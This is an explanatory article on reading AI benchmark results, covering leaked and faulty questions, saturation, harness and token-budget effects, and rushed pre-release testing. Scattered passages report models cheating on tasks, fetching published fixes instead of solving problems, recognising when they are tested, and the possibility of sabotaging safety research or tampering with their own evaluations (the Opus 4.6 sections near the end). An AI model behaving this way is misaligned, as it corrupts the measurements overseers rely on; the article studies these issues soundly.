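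The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index grew from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 and whose developer had promised its weights but not yet released them. The best models already available to download scored 32.

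IT之家 concludes that the new index removed points that models had gained through optimisation for public questions. That may be part of the explanation, but version 5 is also harder. FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of the index, tests whether a code change is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. A change gets zero if it fails any essential check or if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution. This kind of leak can happen regardless of when the model was trained.

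Artificial Analysis now counts only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark. It dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. Dropping problems like these can widen the gap between two models' scores even if nothing has leaked. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and then solve 20 and 10 of the other 40. On all 70 problems they score 71% and 57%, a gap of 14 points. On the remaining 40 they score 50% and 25%, a gap of 25 points.

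The individual results don't divide neatly between public and private tests. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. The widest gaps that IT之家 reports are on HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) and Terminal-Bench-Science, both public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. HLE-Diamond carries 10% of the weight, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public.

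Separating leakage from difficulty would require scores from the same models on equally hard public and private questions. Artificial Analysis may already have suitable data from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The first version had 6,000 questions, 600 of them public. If scores dropped more for open-weight models than for closed ones between the public questions and the other 5,400, that would suggest leakage.

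## What if the test was faulty or has become too easy?

A benchmark can mislead even if none of its questions have leaked. Some official answers may be wrong, and others may have become outdated. The tester may later change the scoring rules or the statistics behind a published figure. A sound benchmark can also become so easy that the best models all get nearly the same score.

### The FrontierMath correction

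FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, originally had 350. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* divides them into 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, the hardest group. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and software marks the answer right or wrong. Reasoning earns no credit, so a correct solution scores zero if the official answer is wrong.

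Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, it found errors in about 1 in 20. In January 2026 it fixed two more Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers. The other had a faulty problem statement, so it reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Even two problems matter, because each of the 48 private Tier 4 problems is worth about two points.

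An AI-assisted review then found far more errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. In Tiers 1–3, the new version fixed 123 problems and dropped 5, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In the hardest tier, it fixed 12 and dropped 7. These changes affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, about eight times the error rate that the second reviews had suggested. A low published error rate can mean that the reviewers missed errors.

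Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all the scores rose but the models' ranking stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5 led at the time, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on an AI consultancy's blog, gives two systems' Tier 4 scores before and after the correction. GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting rose from 35.4% to 72.5%, and Google's AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to 75.6%. The figures come from different sources, and the post describes the differences as only approximate. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 13, 2026* (2026), a newsletter, reports the same rise for GPT-5.5, rounded to 35% and 73%.

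The correction probably explains most of GPT-5.5's 37-point rise, but not all of it. Its earlier score of 35.4% means it solved 17 of the 48 private problems. If all the faulty problems were private, 29 of the 48 were sound, 12 were corrected and 7 were removed. If all 17 successes were on sound problems, the model solved 59% of those (17 ÷ 29). Solving the corrected problems at the same rate would bring its overall score to 59%, a rise of about 24 points. Even if it solved all 12, it would have solved only 29 of the remaining 41 problems, or 71%. Luck or differences between the two runs presumably account for the rest of the rise.

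### Why the ranking held

A simple model of the errors shows how a ranking can survive when the scores don't. Let *e* be the share of problems with wrong official answers, and *p* the share of sound problems that a model can solve. If no model ever matches a wrong answer, then:

observed score = (1 − *e*) × *p*

Every model's score shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch left 172 of 300 problems unchanged, so the factor is 0.57. A model that could solve 85% of sound problems would have scored about 49% on the old version, and no model could have scored above 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old Tiers 1–3, which by this estimate was close to the maximum.

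Faulty problems also shrink the differences between models' scores. Two models that solve 85% and 80% of sound problems would have scored 49% and 46% on the old version. With 290 private problems, each score has a standard error of about three points, so chance could easily have reversed their order. The correction therefore supports trusting the old ranking of models whose scores were far apart, but not of those whose scores were close.

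Even where the models' ranking stayed the same, the size of a lead could change. By Digital Applied's figures, the AI co-mathematician's lead over GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 fell from 12.6 points to 3.1, or little more than one problem. The original lead may have been too large anyway, because the co-mathematician's old score came from a run without the computing limits that applied to other models.

The ranking would also have been less reliable if the errors had favoured some models. A model trained on the official answers could have gained points by repeating the wrong ones. This was a reasonable worry because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of the problems. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems OpenAI had access to with its scores on those Epoch had held back. On Tiers 1–3, the model scored 52% on the problems OpenAI had and 42% on the held-back ones.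 On Tier 4, it scored 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign of an unfair advantage, though the samples are too small to rule out a modest one.

The faulty answers did the most damage to claims about what models could not do. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI assumed an error rate of 10%, which it considered conservative because it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. After allowing for this, it estimated that another 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. But 42% of problems had errors, so faulty answers could explain much or all of that 20%.

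Epoch has calculated new scores for only some older models, described as "a selection of notable models" in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's posts. For a model with only an old Tiers 1–3 score, dividing that score by 0.57 gives a rough upper estimate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 38% on the old version, which suggests at most about 66% on sound problems of the same difficulty. The range of 38% to 66% is a fairer summary of the old result than either number alone.

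### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

Faulty questions don't always lower scores. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, its suggested replacement for SWE-bench Verified, were broken.

The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, although only about 70% of the tasks were sound. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score ((80.3 − 70) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.34). A model can pass a broken task if the tests accept a bad repair, if it guesses a detail that the description leaves out, or if it saw the official repair in training.

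The calculation that works acceptably for FrontierMath fails here because scaling up the 80.3% would give a figure above 100%. To find the true rate, we would have to remove the broken tasks and count the passes among the rest. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is still strong evidence of progress, because the same broken tasks were in the benchmark throughout. But until that recount is done, we can't treat 80.3% as the share of real software faults that a model can repair.

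### Answers that have expired

Some official answers were right when the benchmark's creators wrote them but have since become wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the world's most populous country. The official answer in SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023, is China, so a model that correctly answers India loses the point.

Jiang and colleagues looked for such cases in five widely used tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change over time, then searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the current answers. They counted an official answer as outdated if it differed from what the search found as of 19 July 2025.

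| Benchmark | Released | Outdated share of time-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

A benchmark's age is a poor guide to how many of its answers are outdated. BoolQ and Natural Questions came out in the same year, but BoolQ has the highest share of outdated answers, at 64%, and Natural Questions has the lowest. BoolQ's share is less damaging than it looks, because the outdated questions may still be good tests of reading comprehension. Each question comes with a passage, and a model that answers from an outdated passage has still shown that it can read.

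The shares are also approximate. People who checked a sample of the retrieved answers judged about 90% to be accurate, so some of the apparently outdated answers may have been search errors.

Jiang and colleagues then measured how often eight models lost a point for giving the current answer. GPT-4o mini did so on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, on about 9% to 11%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models lose more points this way, but Llama 3.2 came out two months after GPT-4o mini. The loss seems to depend more on how much a model has learned than on its release date. They tested no frontier models, which have probably learned more current facts and would lose more points.

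The effect on an overall score depends on how many questions are time-sensitive. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions are time-sensitive and a model is wrongly marked down on 24% of those, its score falls by 2.4 points. That hardly matters when comparing models 40 points apart, but it can change which of two leading models scores higher.

A benchmark result from 2019 was scored against answers that were correct at the time, so it may still be a fair record of what that model knew. But if some of those answers are now out of date, a new model tested on the same benchmark loses marks for knowing what has changed. Comparing the two scores then understates progress, the opposite of the error that leaked questions would cause.

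### Scores that change without a new test

A published figure can change even if the model never takes the test again. In March 2026, METR corrected the statistical modelling behind its time horizons, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, enough to cut a ten-hour horizon to eight hours. If horizons double every four months, a 20% drop equals about five or six weeks of progress, so the correction matters when comparing models released within a few months of each other but hardly changes the long-run trend.

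The scoring of cheating had a much larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR gave three estimates, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, equivalent to about 18 months of progress at the same four-month doubling time.

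Only the 11.3-hour value is below METR's 16-hour limit for reliable readings. It is also the most sensible value to quote to show what work the model completes without cheating. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on properly. Anyone who quotes one of these values should say how METR treated the cheating.

Technical failures during a test require similar decisions. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection problems affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch sent those straight to scoring, which generally meant counting them as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. Leaving out the eight would raise that only to 2.5%, so the rule made little difference here. For a model that solved most of the problems it could attempt, the same rule could lower the score by more than ten points.

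### When the best models are too close to separate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from developers' reports and highly cited papers, using scores from public leaderboards. Its saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the gap that chance could produce.

For a score *s* on a benchmark with *n* questions, the usual standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with its square root, because otherwise the few benchmarks with enormous numbers of questions would appear almost free of uncertainty. They combine the standard errors of the first and fifth scores into one standard error for the gap, then calculate:

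*R* = (first score − fifth score) ÷ standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise, while an index near 0 means the benchmark separates the models well. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

Take a benchmark with 400 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. The square root of 400 is 20, so the standard error of the gap is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 20) ≈ 0.095. *R* is then 0.04 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 0.42, and the index is about 0.84, which is high. The result depends heavily on the decision to use the square root:

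| Number of questions used in the formula | Saturation index | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 20 | 0.84 | High |
| 400 | 0.03 | Low |

Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. When they used the number of questions in their formula instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48% did. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed in either case. So the study is good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the claim that nearly half are saturated depends on the formula.

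A benchmark can have a high index without being too easy. The formula treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models bunched around 20% would also get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that better models may later spread the scores out again. Wrong official answers could also bunch scores together by keeping several strong models just below the same artificial limit.

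A benchmark's age is a weaker guide to saturation than people might expect. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant, although age was one of the more consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed several properties together. The figure for new benchmarks is more useful because it means that even a recently released benchmark may no longer separate the best models.

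Benchmarks with more questions were also less saturated in the study, but the number of questions is part of the saturation formula, so some of that relationship is built in. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to show that keeping questions private makes no difference. Privacy may still be worthwhile for preventing leaks.

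### What a saturated benchmark still shows

A saturated benchmark can establish a minimum level of competence. If a model answers 485 of 500 sound, unleaked questions correctly (97%), its true success rate on questions of that kind is very likely above 95%, however many other models reach the same score. But that score is weak evidence of how the model would do on harder questions, and no evidence of which of two models at 97% is better.

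The same benchmark can also reveal a regression. Suppose a model's score on this 500-question test falls from 97% to 90% after an update. The standard error of the difference is √((0.97 × 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 500) ≈ 0.015, so the seven-point drop is about 4.5 standard errors and almost certainly real. An improvement from 97% to 98% would be only about one standard error. A company that no longer uses an easy benchmark to choose between models therefore still has a reason to run it after every update.

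As scores approach 100%, faulty questions account for more of the failures. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that scores 97% may be answering everything correctly. A model that scores 99% has probably matched some of the wrong answers, which is a sign that the test leaked into its training data. Someone should read the failures before treating them as evidence of what the model can't do.

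### Checking whether an old score was later revised

Corrections often don't reach the articles and charts that quote the original figure. On 1 August 2026, seven weeks after the FrontierMath correction, the data notes for Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still described 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, instead of 295. A short check catches most such cases:

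1. Find out which version of the benchmark produced the score. If the source gives only a date, compare it with the release dates of the versions.
2. Read the change log on the website of whoever maintains the benchmark, and look for any warning that its questions are faulty.
3. Look for a new score for the same model, under the same settings. If there is one, use it.
4. Search the tester's later reports. Anthropic's correction of Claude Opus 4's cheating rate, for example, appeared in the report on Opus 4.1.

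If a benchmark has been corrected and a model has no score on the new version, its old score shouldn't go in the same chart as the new ones. A large gap between two models on the old version is usually still worth reporting, as long as both were given the same test under the same rules.

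## Did the test show the model at its best?

A benchmark with correct answers and no leaks can still give a misleading score if the test conditions hold the model back. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Testers can change the harness, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts or token budget, and each can move the score while the model's weights stay the same.

### One model, two harnesses

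ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with human players. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra's top score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The harnesses differ in what the model carries over from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations (compaction) instead of cutting them off.

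| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Effort hardly mattered in the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

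OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem, which OpenAI had found with an older model that July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol scored 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

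### How much the harness usually matters

The ARC-AGI-3 gap is unusually large. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness makes up to "an 11% difference" for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or proportions of the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as points, which is probably right because the scores are percentages. If Epoch meant proportions, 11% of GPT-5's published 74.9% would be about 8 points.

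Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between comparable frontier models. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. The top six models were within 4.9 points of each other on the standardised harness. But this comparison favours their argument, because models picked from the top of a leaderboard are bound to have similar scores.

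Most published harness comparisons also run each pairing of model and harness only once, so part of the difference may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked for this by repeating runs with nothing changed. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as running the same harness again.

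Four of the models also attempted 445 other tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses on those tasks, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. The large differences they found depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, but on the 45 hard tasks it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model.

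Other tests had similar results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product beat METR's default harnesses for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models in three harnesses and found that the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

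These findings are compatible if a harness matters most when it deprives the model of something it needs. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded Sol's reasoning. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens of text at a time, which is very little for a coding task. Under that limit, a harness that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The harnesses that Liu and Han compared probably impose no such handicap on most SWE-bench tasks. Knowing whether a harness cut off the model's history or tools is therefore more useful for judging an old score than knowing which harness was used.

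### Token budgets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on a task, and a low cap can hide a great deal of ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. That time horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

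A token cap limits models most on the longest tasks. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A model can therefore appear unable to do long tasks when it has only run out of tokens.

The larger budgets are not especially expensive. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5 percentage points per doubling.

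More tokens help much less on some other benchmarks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more than the usual budgets:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
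| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has an uncertainty of 11 points in either direction. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large. That doesn't explain the HealthBench result. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

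Newer models generally make better use of a large token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in cybersecurity time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With the same small budget, an older model therefore probably scored closer to its limit than a current model does. AISI still uses the 2.5 million token cap for its long-running series to keep models comparable over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the cap understates what frontier models can do.

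### Repeated attempts

A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10). A score can therefore depend more on whether the tester reports the first attempt or the best of ten than on which model was tested.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget, and counted a success if any attempt was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, presumably because each short attempt had too few tokens for a hard problem. The newest models gained least from extra attempts, and some did worse than with a single long one.

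### Why failures go out of date sooner

An old finding that a model could do something usually deserves more weight today than an old finding that it couldn't. Later tools can't change the fact that the tested system did the task, but a failure shows only that one configuration did not succeed in the attempts it had.

A failed result can become outdated in two ways. A later model may succeed, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy, or the original model may succeed under better conditions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the ARC-AGI-3 game. Even a newer checkpoint of the same model may succeed. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range, but a newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

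If a model's success rate was still rising when the tokens ran out, its score is only a lower bound on what it could do. If the rate had levelled off well before the cap, more tokens alone probably wouldn't have helped, though a different harness might have. A failure that persists across large token budgets and several good harnesses is fairly strong evidence about that model, much stronger than a failure in a short test, but it doesn't rule out success by the model's successor.

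### When a success is weak evidence

A single success may be luck. A model that solves a task only 2% of the time has about a 10% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but only a 0.4% chance of two or more. McFadyen and colleagues therefore counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two separate attempts solved it. Even a rare success can matter if someone can easily keep trying, as an attacker often can, but it is much less useful to an employer who needs the work done correctly the first time.

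The model may also have cheated, in which case a high score doesn't show that it can do the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and compares the model's results on public data with its results on data it hasn't seen. Accuracy was typically 25 points lower on the unseen data in runs that the benchmark's judges classed as cheating, and half a point lower in the other runs.

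A model with web access can look up the answer to a programming problem instead of solving it. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and repeated the experiment offline. Readers of an older coding result should check whether the model had web access.

A newer model can also fail at a task its predecessor genuinely solved. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. It hasn't yet published the analysis, so it is unclear how much of this is chance. If two equally good models each make five attempts at a task they solve half the time, the newer one will do worse 38% of the time. Still, some losses are probably real, so an old success doesn't prove that the current version can do the same task.

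### Separating better models from better tools

When a product improves over two years, both its model and its harness have usually changed. To separate their effects, a tester can run the old model in the new harness, or several generations of models in one harness.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It found no statistically significant improvement, and some early releases did better than later ones. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. If Qwen Code users saw better results over that period, newer models were probably the main reason. But 50 tasks are too few to rule out a small gain, and other harnesses may have improved more.

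AISI instead kept the conditions fixed and compared different models. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose almost sixfold, from 1.7 with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, according to AISI, which is a much smaller gain than the one from newer models.

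The ARC-AGI-3 scores show why a comparison needs to hold either the model or the harness fixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol was scored on the Standard harness and Astra on the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so 55 points of the 92-point gap came from the newer model and 37 from the change of harness.

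That split depends on which change is counted first. On the public games, Sol gained 25 points from settings much like the Provider Adapter's. If it gained as much on the unpublished games behind the 7.8%, the harness would account for 25 points of the gap and the model for 67. The new harness helped Astra more than Sol, so no single split is correct, but the model accounts for more than half of the gap in either order.

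### The 2023 estimate and what came after

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was until recently the best-known source of figures for gains without retraining. It reviewed published results on techniques such as tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold.

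Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into the models and products they release, so multiplying a current model's ability by five to allow for better tools would count many of the same gains twice.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues returned to the question with data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports both accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, a specialised harness achieved the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. After allowing for cost and benchmark, the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. But most of their comparisons use the same general harness as the baseline, so if that harness is weak, the alternatives will look better than they are. They also have no data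 on how harnesses have improved over time.

None of these newer studies measures gains in training compute, so they neither confirm nor refute the fivefold figure. They show that one multiplier won't work for every case, since the measured effect of better tools ranges from nothing detectable across 35 releases of Qwen Code to a threefold gain for Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

### What ordinary users get

A heavily tuned harness may show what a model can do but overstate what people get from the product. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning it to the test, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some specialised harnesses would do worse on other work.

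Generous scoring has a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and gave credit if any was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a patient asking for advice would have received the worse one.

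In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues also told the model whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer with a set of tests or an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but not for most medical or legal questions, where nobody has the answer at hand.

But a plain harness can be further from ordinary use than a tuned one. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and Codex already keep the model's reasoning and use compaction, so its higher ARC-AGI-3 scores are closer to what customers get. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher scores, but the argument is reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, which it used to build maze solvers and search programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the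 human players had no such help.

The right test conditions depend on what the result is for. A company choosing a product needs scores from the settings its staff will use, while someone comparing models needs scores from the same harness and budget for each. A security agency needs to know what a capable attacker could achieve, so it should give most weight to the best result anyone has obtained without cheating. It should treat a score from a basic harness or a small budget as a minimum.

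## What is a hurried pre-release test worth?

Outside testers rarely have enough time before a release to use large token budgets, try several harnesses and make repeated attempts. They may get only a few days with a new model. The developer then publishes their findings in a system card, which people keep quoting for as long as the model is in use.

### How long testers get

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often allow much less. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

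GPT-5 was one of the better cases. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside testers, including METR, and says the longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks but no more than three. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI had given testers much more access than usual, which allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. Even three weeks, though, is three-quarters of the period in the Code.

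| Model | Outside testers | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Not named | More than 5 weeks at the longest |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | 3 to 5 weeks at the longest |
| GPT-5 | Nine organisations | 2 to 3 weeks at the longest |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 15 business days up to its final report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days |

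The figures for Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 come from the Future of Life Institute. Outsiders can't easily check the two longest windows, because xAI and Google didn't name their testers. SecureBio's 15 days run from its first access to its final report, and SecureBio had the updated launch candidates for only the last week.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to test a model. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they could use it. The cap alone can make a test take longer than the time allowed. Suppose a tester needs 1,000 runs of 5 million tokens each, or 5 billion tokens. At a million tokens a minute, that takes about three and a half days. If four testers share the allowance equally, each needs about two weeks.

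### What outside testers learned about Claude Opus 4.6

AISI had three days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and used them to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if it worked inside an AI company. It found no sabotage, according to the system card Anthropic published in February 2026. It also found that the model refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5.

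Three days were probably enough to establish the drop in refusals, which is large and which Anthropic also found in its own tests. The tests gave much weaker evidence that the model doesn't sabotage research. AISI warned that it might do so extremely rarely, or only when it was confident of not being caught. The model was also better than its predecessors at recognising tests. When AISI showed it a simulated conversation and a real one, it picked out the simulated one 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

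Apollo Research received one early checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary testing it saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. In the system card, Apollo warns readers not to treat the work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

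Apollo refused to report only that it had found nothing seriously wrong. Such a report would have reassured many readers but been less informative. Apollo and AISI also disagreed about how often Opus 4.6 mentions being tested. Apollo observed high levels of such remarks, while AISI found them in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for Opus 4.5. They used different scenarios and may have had different checkpoints, so neither finding gives a general rate for the model.

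### Anthropic on its own time pressure

Developers run short of time too. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful aims could in principle have tampered with its own evaluation. Anthropic thought this unlikely because its training methods seldom produce such aims and it had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evaluations presumably ran on software that the model had helped to debug.

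An ordinary mistake seems more likely. Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and a bug introduced that way could change a score even if the model has no harmful aims.

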